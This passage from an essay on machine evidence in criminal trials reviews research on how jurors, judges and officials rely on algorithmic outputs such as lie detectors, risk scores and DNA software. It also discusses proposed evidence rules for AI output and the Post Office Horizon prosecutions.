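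The blog post *Tribe's reaction to probability at trial* (2012) explains that this part of Tribe's article concerned the use of mathematics to decide what happened on one particular occasion, not cases where the legal question is itself statistical, such as whether an employer hires men at a higher rate than women. LLRX also quotes a later book's reply that courts cannot do without quantitative methods and should make sure that the mathematics is sound. Sound mathematics would prevent misleading numbers, but Tribe's worry about intent, which he did not test on jurors, applies to correct numbers too.

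### Judging before or after seeing the output

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the point at which people see an AI's assessment affects their judgment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment from a supposed AI system, which they could confirm or change. The researchers had invented the system's assessments, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other gave it afterwards.

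| Participants who gave accurate answers | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment in both cases, AI right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had already seen its assessment were much less accurate than people who judged before seeing it. But once the second group also saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the first group's 34.2%.

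Only 25 of the 150 participants (17%) adopted the AI's wrong answer, while about 45% were left unsure and chose "medium". In a criminal trial, a juror who sees only a medium probability of guilt should acquit. An output that wrongly implicates an innocent defendant might therefore do less harm than the accuracy figures suggest, but one that wrongly clears a guilty defendant could easily prevent a conviction. An official who needs less proof than a jury could wrongly decide against an innocent person or clear a guilty one.

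In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who saw it first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8, respectively. Both differences were medium-sized, at about half a standard deviation. They again disappeared after the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment. At that point, 31.3% of them answered all three cases accurately, compared with 29.5% of the other group. The benefit of seeing a correct assessment first was large in the first experiment but not statistically significant in the second.

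Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the cases easy, particularly in the second experiment, so it is worrying that a wrong output had any effect. But participants had all the evidence on the screen, so the experiments could not show whether an algorithm stops people from looking for more. At a trial, looking for more evidence is mainly the lawyers' job. A defence lawyer who assumes that the signal log is correct will not ask for the clock's maintenance records, and the jurors will not hear about them.

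### Mock jurors and a bullet-matching program

Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, studied algorithmic evidence of a kind jurors might hear. They analysed the answers of 569 American adults who read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in a car. A firearms examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result. Some participants also read about an algorithm that compares scratches on bullets and produces a score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.989 when the examiner reported a match and 0.034 when the examiner reported no match.

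Rogers and Vanderplas did not detect any change in how reliable, credible or scientific participants thought the evidence was when the algorithm was added. Participants also did not seem to treat the score as the probability that Cole was guilty. However, 89% of them had already put the examiner's comparison in one of the top two categories of reliability, so the algorithm had little room to raise the ratings. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so participants never had to choose between them. The experiment shows that jurors trust firearms examiners a great deal but leaves open whether they would believe a faulty program.

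The study provides some evidence about crowding out. Of the 182 participants who heard that the bullets matched, 62% voted to convict Cole. Those who voted to acquit put the average chance that the gun had been used in the crime at 76%, but the chance that Cole had committed it at only 60%. They evidently understood that linking the gun to the crime did not establish who fired it. Some of those who voted to convict may have overlooked this difference, or they may have thought the gun's presence in the car was enough.

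Rogers and Vanderplas cite two other findings that bear on Tribe's prediction. Schweitzer and colleagues (2011) showed people brain images while asking them to evaluate a defendant's mental state, and the images had no effect when they added no information. Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave jurors fingerprint evidence with likelihood ratios from 10 to 100,000, and the size of the ratio did not significantly change how likely jurors thought it was that the defendant had left the prints. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 10 should make a juror 91% confident, and a ratio of 100,000 should make a juror nearly certain. These jurors gave too little weight to the difference between a weak match and a very strong one, rather than being overpowered by large numbers.

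*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* gave participants conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI system in cases with or without mitigating circumstances. According to a later reanalysis, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, the mitigating circumstances changed the sentences participants chose, but it made no significant difference which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people still respond to the facts of a case when a machine offers an answer.

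None of these experiments tests Tribe's prediction directly. Researchers could do so by giving every mock juror the same weak evidence that a driver saw a red light and varying only how precisely a machine had measured his speed. If greater precision made jurors surer that he saw the light, the measurement would be distracting them from the question of whether he was aware of it.

### Algorithms that accuse people of lying

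A lie-detection algorithm gives jurors an assessment of whether someone is lying, and the most informative experiments on it suggest that reliance depends on whether people ask for its help. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart, which it did correctly 67% of the time. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. They earned 50p for a correct judgment, and the writer could lose money if they called the statement a lie.

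One group had no access to the algorithm, a second automatically received its prediction, and a third could buy the prediction for 5p. In the third group, 31% bought it. The reported rates imply the following results for every 1,000 statements.

| | Liars accused | Truthful people accused | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 78 | 114 | 465 |
| People who all saw its prediction | 184 | 120 | 565 |
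| People who could buy its prediction | 163 | 155 | 508 |
| The algorithm alone | 404 | 235 | 669 |

Showing everyone the prediction more than doubled the number of liars accused but hardly changed the number of truthful people accused. Participants in that group evidently did not follow it blindly, since they accused only 40% of the writers it labelled as liars, compared with 85% among participants who had paid for the prediction.

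In a fourth group, von Schenk and colleagues let people request the prediction but then withheld it. Those who had asked for it made accusations 28% of the time and the others 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people who bought the prediction were not simply keener to accuse others. It seems that either choosing to consult the algorithm made people more willing to act on it, or people who consult algorithms trust them more. Either explanation matters in criminal justice, where a detective or prosecutor may decide whether to use a tool long before a juror hears about it.

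People can also trust an algorithm too little. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and operations, each with a judgment and confidence score from a fictitious lie detector. Participants followed a detector with 89% accuracy more than one with 54% accuracy. But the higher the confidence score, the further they departed from the detector's judgment, especially when the statement was judged to be a lie. Their involvement either reduced the detector's accuracy or made no difference. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) found that when people could adjust or overrule a lie detector, its accuracy fell from 69% to roughly chance level.

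Some of the pattern that Loconte and colleagues found may reflect caution, because someone who stays near the middle of a scale will always be further from an extreme score than from a mild one. They suggest that people also overestimate their ability to spot lies and dislike accusing anyone. That reluctance may be weaker in court, because the prosecutor has already made the accusation and a juror only has to agree with it.

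### What judges do with risk scores

Researchers know more about real judges than about real jurors, because courts record what judges do with risk scores. Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed systematically from the recommendations. The study detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in the number of people sent to prison.

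In an earlier working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also report that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, so the scores affected individual defendants even though the overall results barely changed. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity made people complacent.

The best evidence on bail comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. A judge received the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the recommendation did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted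 Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. The full sample of 1,891 later showed no significant change in errors for either sex.

In the cases with a recommendation, the judge's decision matched it about 70% of the time, but some of those matches may be coincidence rather than deference. If a judge and a tool each independently favoured release without cash bail in 80% of cases, they would both favour release in 64% of cases and cash bail in 4%, and so agree 68% of the time. A trial that withholds the recommendation at random shows what the judge would have done without it.

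*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It finds no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. Similarly, in laboratory research, people who had predicted whether a defendant would reoffend changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, also reported in the review, found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

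Their conclusion may not apply to evidence about historical facts. A judge who sees a defendant's record has her own opinion about the risk he poses, formed over years of similar cases, and can weigh it against the score. A juror can discount a program's answer about whose DNA is in a mixed sample, but she has no opinion of her own to put in its place. Judges' independence from risk scores is therefore weak evidence that jurors would resist a wrong result from a DNA program.

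### What override rates can and cannot show

Prison officials in Catalonia seem to behave very differently from the judges in the American studies. They use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and its results influence parole decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the system. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that these professionals disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. They also cite figures showing that only 18% of prisoners RisCanvi classified as high-risk reoffended.

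The Spanish legal scholar Daniel Martínez Cristóbal blames RisCanvi and VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of gender-based violence, for leading professionals to disregard their own judgment. But officials who accept a high-risk rating are not necessarily approving a bad algorithm's output. The 18% reoffending rate among prisoners rated high-risk does not show that the ratings are mistaken. If only 5% of other prisoners reoffended, those rated high-risk would be more than three times as likely to do so, and the system would have identified the right group. The danger is that an official may read "high risk" as "will probably reoffend".

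A low override rate does not prove deference either. Most prisoners may be easy to classify, so an official working alone would give the same rating. Agudo and colleagues point out that people help select the information RisCanvi considers, so some human judgment enters before the system produces a rating. They add that a second person must approve any change to the rating. An official who disagrees may decide that a small change is not worth the trouble, in which case the unchanged rating reflects a fault in the procedure rather than trust in the algorithm.

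Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, describes it in ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza* as about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. Its accuracy would help explain why officials agree with it, but its leniency makes their agreement more suspicious, because stricter experts who decided independently should sometimes have raised the rating. The 3.2% figure is compatible with some deference, but it is not enough on its own to work out how much.

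A better test is whether people follow an algorithm when it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied this in Pennsylvania, where a fault had caused a child-welfare tool to display incorrect risk scores. The staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, and apparently used it. An equivalent test of RisCanvi would count how often officials had changed ratings that a later audit showed to be wrong. An audit by the firm Dribia could help (Euronews, 2024). Dribia found no serious discrimination by age, sex or nationality, but said that RisCanvi failed to detect the risk from prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison.

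Frequent overrides are no more conclusive, because judges may depart from an algorithm for bad reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted departures from the recommendation in Virginia. Some of these departures may have been defensible. A risk score does not measure blame, so a judge might think that a young offender deserves less punishment even if he is more likely to reoffend. But departures were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests prejudice.

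Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges to find out which ones override an algorithm well. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. They were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. Less successful judges tended to jail defendants with an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges chose information that helped. This explanation is tentative because the study included so few judges.

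An override may also be less thoughtful than it looks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. In one experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a two-factor rule best described how 75.5% of the participants decided. A judge who rejects a risk score because the current charge is serious may therefore be replacing the program's formula with a cruder one of her own. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict judges' decisions and found that following the model would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. The model kept the judges' usual policy but left out their inconsistencies, so those inconsistencies made outcomes worse on average.

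Judges can be right to override an algorithm, and in the randomised trial they frequently were. The PSA alone made more mistakes than the judge and recommended cash bail too often.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The results of Agudo and colleagues cast doubt on the simplest remedy, making people judge before they see the algorithm's answer, but other experiments are more favourable. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate were those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's prediction and then answered again. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who decided first in a task about food were less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, though some still did.

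The difference may be partly due to what participants were asked the second time. Green and Chen's participants gave their own prediction again, whereas participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments had to confirm or change the machine's assessment. A court could therefore ask a judge to write down her view before opening a risk score, and then to revise that view rather than the score. Agudo and colleagues would go further: the person would decide, the AI would serve only as a second opinion, and someone else would resolve any disagreement. This would be harder with jurors, who hear machine evidence along with all the other evidence and vote only at the end.

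Courts can also require judges to give reasons for their decisions. No experiment on legal decisions seems to isolate the effect of this, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect probably depends on which decisions need reasons, because a judge who must explain only her departures from a tool will find it easier to agree with it. To discourage deference, a court would need to require reasons for agreeing too. A legislature may instead want to encourage agreement. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and required judges to justify some departures from release. Stevenson (2018) found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, and that judges gradually returned to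 their old habits.

Information about errors has clearer benefits. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people relied more on the more accurate detector, so they can use a percentage to decide how far to trust a machine overall. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) notes that von Schenk and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the lie detector was, which may partly explain why those who bought its predictions trusted them so much. Officials who use RisCanvi do not normally see its error rate either.

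But a juror cannot tell from an overall error rate which outputs are wrong. If she learns that a detector is right 89% of the time, she has good reason to follow it more often, but she will also follow more of its mistakes. The relevant rate may also be in dispute. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, cites an official study of 410 Catalan prisoners on temporary release. In that study, 42.7% of those RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. The 18% figure implies that 82% of high-risk prisoners did not reoffend. The two figures cover different groups and ratings, and an official could not easily tell which one applied to a particular prisoner.

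Jurors may not give error information the weight it deserves. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Justice, describes an experiment in which a forensic scientist's experience influenced mock jurors more than whether anyone had validated the method, although that experience did not seem to affect their verdicts. Roth's proposal that a human expert should vouch for a machine could therefore make jurors more confident in a program that nobody had tested properly, if the expert is experienced and likeable. Written warnings, such as those that *State v. Loomis* requires when Wisconsin judges receive certain risk scores, may share the weakness of any general caution, which does not help a judge find the mistake in a particular score.

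Interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, may help the people who challenge evidence more than those who have to decide what it is worth. A judge who can see that a score is high mainly because of an arrest that never happened can discount it. But in an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model, those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Estimating apartment prices is very different from weighing evidence in a criminal trial, and a lawyer with weeks to examine a model could make better use of its details than a volunteer with a few minutes.

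Training is hard to evaluate because it can make people more sceptical without improving their judgment. A juror who distrusts every machine will reject true outputs as well as false ones. In *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues accounted for this by testing whether an educational video, alone or with special jury instructions, could help mock jurors distinguish good forensic testimony from bad, rather than just lower their opinion of both.

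Professional experience does not seem to adequately replace training. Agudo and colleagues cite research by Green and Chen indicating that laypeople and professionals respond to risk algorithms in much the same way. Professionals can still benefit from a good tool. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), a version of RisCanvi improved the predictions of members of the public, students and practitioners in relevant fields, and people who worked with the system.

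### How human oversight can protect a bad tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from research of this kind. After examining 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms, Green argues that people usually cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes flawed tools seem legitimate. A government can answer complaints about an unreliable or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, without having to show that the algorithm should be used at all.

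Oversight can also move blame to the wrong person. Suppose a state buys an inaccurate risk tool, a judge follows it in 500 cases, and one of those cases ends in a murder by someone the tool rated as safe. The state can say that the judge was free to disagree, and the judge can say that she relied on the official tool. Meanwhile, the people who chose the tool attract little attention. Agudo and colleagues similarly complain that people praise the algorithm when a system works but blame the human supervisor when it fails.

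The evidence only partly supports Green's first criticism. The Pennsylvania staff resisted faulty scores, and the judge in the randomised trial did better than the PSA would have done alone, so removing either of them would have made decisions worse. But those successes depended on people having useful information of their own, which a policy that merely requires a human signature does not guarantee. The criticism is strongest where the supervisor has no information that the algorithm lacks, as when a clerk approves a score after reading only the score.

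Green's second criticism applies whether or not people defer to algorithms. If judges ignore a tool, as they increasingly seemed to do in Virginia, oversight still lets the government keep a tool that achieves little. He therefore wants agencies to bear the burden of proof before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review its case. A court that wanted jurors to supervise a program for detecting wantonness could not produce such evidence today, because researchers have not tested whether jurors would notice the program's mistakes.

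## Evidence rules for what machines may say at trial

A judge can test evidence before jurors hear it, so courts need not leave it to jurors to catch a program's mistakes. American federal courts already do this with expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* test, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The other side can then cross-examine the expert in front of the jury.

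Machine output can avoid both checks, because nobody can cross-examine a program and Rule 702 may not apply if no expert testifies. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A witness who "pressed the button" presents facial recognition evidence with no idea how the system works. A party can even offer output without a witness, using only a written certificate of authenticity. The hearsay rule rarely excludes machine output, because most American courts hold, as in *Goldsmith*, that only a person can make a statement.

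*Machine Testimony* opens with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, who was charged with illegally re-entering the United States and claimed that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had read her position from a GPS device and entered the coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. Because a program had placed it, the court treated it much like a physical object and left any errors to be dealt with under the rules on authentication.

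In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with information conveyed by animals and with statements by people who never come to court. Cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in any of these, and she argues that the rules give litigants too few other ways to expose them.

### Testing a source that cannot answer questions

Lawyers traditionally distrust hearsay because the absent speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, forgotten or misperceived. Roth describes similar "black box dangers" for machines. A program may produce falsehoods by design, whether a programmer wrote the fault or the program learned it from data. Its output may be ambiguous, as when a prison official takes "high risk" to mean that someone will probably reoffend. The program may also analyse an event wrongly, as the Alcotest did when it lost one of six breath readings.

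She does not want a broad rule that excludes risky machines the way the hearsay rule excludes absent witnesses. The hearsay rule relies on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which do not suit machines. Courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are unreliable, so excluding all mach evidence would often leave worse evidence. The hearsay rule is unpopular even when applied to people, because it excludes much relevant evidence and little research supports its exceptions.

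Roth would instead help jurors and lawyers judge how accurate a machine is. Some of her safeguards apply before any case begins. Legislators could require developers to test software and measure how well a learning system performs. They could also require "adversarial design", in which people with competing interests help choose a program's variables and assumptions. For DNA software, defence experts might help decide how the program treats missing parts of a profile.

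Other safeguards apply once someone has been charged. The defence could run the program with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. For example, it could rerun a DNA program assuming that four people contributed to a sample instead of three. The defence could also demand a machine's earlier outputs, just as American prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses. In the collision case, the driver's lawyer might ask for speed readings from other recorders of the same model in crashes where video had independently established the car's actual speed.

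Roth would require disclosure of source code only if the defence needs it to scrutinise the machine's output properly. American courts have disagreed on this. In 2015 a California appeals court let the maker of the DNA program TrueAllele keep its code secret from a murder defendant, while in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court gave another murder defendant's experts access under a confidentiality order. The New Jersey approach seems better, since it can protect a company's trade secrets without preventing the defence from finding errors. But many companies will resist it. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the developers of many of the most capable forensic tools are reluctant to reveal their methods.

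Ontario may go further in civil cases. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a rules committee there has asked the attorney general to approve a framework that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how its developers trained it, and what prompts they gave it. Disclosing prompts matters because a lawyer could ask a language model the same question twenty times and show the court only the answer that most helps their case.

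Roth's safeguards also include corroboration, such as requiring a second system to reach the same result. Competing programs sometimes disagree. In a New York murder case that ended in 2016, TrueAllele's result for DNA from the victim's fingernail was inconclusive, but STRMix linked the DNA to the defendant, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the STRMix result and later acquitted Hillary.

How much a second system adds depends on whether it can make the same mistake as the first. Suppose each of two programs wrongly implicates one innocent person in 100. If their errors are independent, both will implicate the same innocent person only once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each program's errors come from a contaminated sample that both programs analyse, both will be wrong about once in 200 cases. A red-light camera that takes its timing from the signal's controller would likewise add little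 to the signal log, and a bystander's dashcam would add much more.

A New York bill would require independent, admissible evidence that "substantially" supports the output of AI that generates new information or reaches conclusions, according to Law360's *NY Bill Proposes New Admissibility Rules For AI Evidence*. This would prevent a conviction based on one program alone, but a judge who already found the output convincing might accept weak supporting evidence.

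### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers focused on the gap in Rule 702. Their proposed Rule 707 would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The judge could admit the output only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The version the committee published for comment in August 2025 exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

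Furman's committee began studying AI evidence in 2023. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to seek publication, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, agreed in June, and the public had until 16 February 2026 to comment. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

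Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that parties might have to prove the reliability of location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Commenters also found the exemption for simple instruments vague. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers the car's recorder in the collision case, which computes speed with simple arithmetic but does so inside a complicated computer.

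Others feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, and several commenters thought it would let parties introduce AI output without an expert. This fear is partly misplaced, because parties can already do so and the rule would add a reliability test. But a formal procedure might make more parties willing to try.

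In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness at a January 2026 hearing objected to applying Rule 702's vocabulary for human experts to machines and urged the committee to write separate standards for them. The committee's Reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, replied that separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert relied on AI, because the judge would have to apply both. Commenters also disagreed about cost. Experts who can analyse a complex system are expensive, so a poor litigant might be unable to offer good machine evidence or to challenge a richer opponent's bad evidence.

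The Department of Justice considers the problem hypothetical and says judges can already insist on an expert. Federal defenders disagree. Nicole Owens, who leads the federal defender's office in Idaho, told the committee that such evidence is already appearing in their cases. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people. Copying the phone may not require an expert, but an expert would otherwise do the work of the AI tool. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for a similar reason.

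On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet. It considered three redrafts, and its members preferred the one that would ordinarily require an expert to establish reliability but allow exceptions.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
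| What the party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same requirements, written out in the rule |
| Whether an expert must establish reliability | Not specified | Ordinarily, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a judge may accept them without proof |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text of the rule | Required |

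Under the explanatory note to the redraft, judges would ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its training data represented the relevant population, and whether independent researchers could get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless an expert explains how the developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. That exception is sensible because a system tested on thousands of known cases may deserve more trust than one whose developer can only give a plausible account of its reasoning.

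The Standing Committee took no action in June and left the proposal for further study. On 15 October the drafting committee heard expert panels in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. They also discussed a separate draft rule on deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, where the question is whether evidence is genuine, not whether a genuine output is correct. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, and the committee appeared divided. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

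Defining AI for the rule is difficult. The redraft uses a 2020 statute's definition, which covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments to meet objectives that people set. Read literally, this includes the computer that decides when a traffic light changes. Yet probably neither version of the rule would apply to that computer's evidence that the light was red, because a pedestrian could testify to the same thing without being an expert. Rule 707 would matter much more for DNA software or a drowsiness alert than for the color of the light in Roth's example.

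### Treating AI output as hearsay

The American evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule would normally stop the officer from repeating another person's conclusion. To close this gap, Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which of them to admit.

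In the officer's case, both proposals would probably keep the evidence out, but Bellin's would take less effort. The judge might have to hear argument about validation studies under Rule 707, but could exclude the testimony at once under the hearsay rule unless the prosecution found an exception. That is a considerable advantage in small cases, where nobody can afford a dispute about training data.

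The hearsay exceptions fit machines unevenly. Those for dying declarations and excited outbursts rest on beliefs about when people tell the truth, so they don't obviously apply to a program. The exception for an organisation's regularly kept records fits better, but it could admit false ones. For example, if a state agency ran a system like MiDAS every night, its false fraud findings would be regularly kept records. Under the federal version of this exception, the person opposing a record generally has to show that it is untrustworthy, which is difficult without access to the system. Courts could add disclosure duties, but they would then need much of what Roth recommends.

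Bellin's proposal also has to define artificial intelligence, a question that divided the panellists in Boston. Its great merit is that it initially puts the burden on the party with the machine. English law shows what can happen when the other side bears it.

### The Post Office and its computer

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had called this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The prosecution had to prove that the machine had worked only if the defendant produced such evidence.

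Meanwhile, the Post Office was installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in thousands of branches. Subpostmasters, who ran these branches under contract, were liable for money missing from their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often brought its own prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting. It prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015.

To challenge the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults in Horizon, and nearly all of that evidence belonged to the Post Office or Fujitsu. Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey where the accounts appeared to be about £74,000 short. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon before her trial in 2010, and a defence expert suggested ways it might have failed. Without the underlying records, he could show little more than that such failures were possible. The jury convicted her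 of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Two years later, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon or disclose them, and had in effect expected defendants to prove that no money was missing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

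The presumption was only partly to blame. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and it broke that duty. But the presumption made the breach far more harmful, because the computer's figures still counted as proof when the Post Office did not disclose the faults.

The prosecutions also show how much a mistake about what happened can affect the judgment of blame. Theft requires dishonesty, and Misra's jurors were free to decide that she had been honest. But once they accepted that £74,000 had disappeared from a branch she controlled, few innocent explanations were left. Leaving the question of dishonesty to people could not protect her from a mistake about whether money was missing.

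In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption. It proposed to consider evidence that software generates, but not ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes a December 2025 article, written in response to the Ministry's request, that applies the English hearsay rule to chatbots. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025.

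Restoring the old rule would be a weak reform, because an employee who knew nothing of Horizon's bugs could have honestly certified that it was working. Around 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a more useful reform. A party relying on a computer would first disclose its records of known errors, security checks and changes to the software. If those records raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable. This would have forced the Post Office to reveal what subpostmasters could not find out. The proposal would also cover conventional programs like Horizon, which calculated balances without AI. The May 2026 redraft of Rule 707 probably would not have applied to Horizon.

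### When a machine reports "reckless driving detected"

Reliability rules do not limit what a machine's output may be about. A car maker might design a system that displays "reckless driving detected" when it registers certain patterns of speed and braking. If the alert appeared before a collision, a prosecutor would want jurors to see it.

The obvious objection comes from Rule 704(b), which bars expert witnesses in criminal cases from giving an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence. Congress added the rule in 1984, after a jury that had heard conflicting testimony from psychiatrists found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity for shooting President Reagan.

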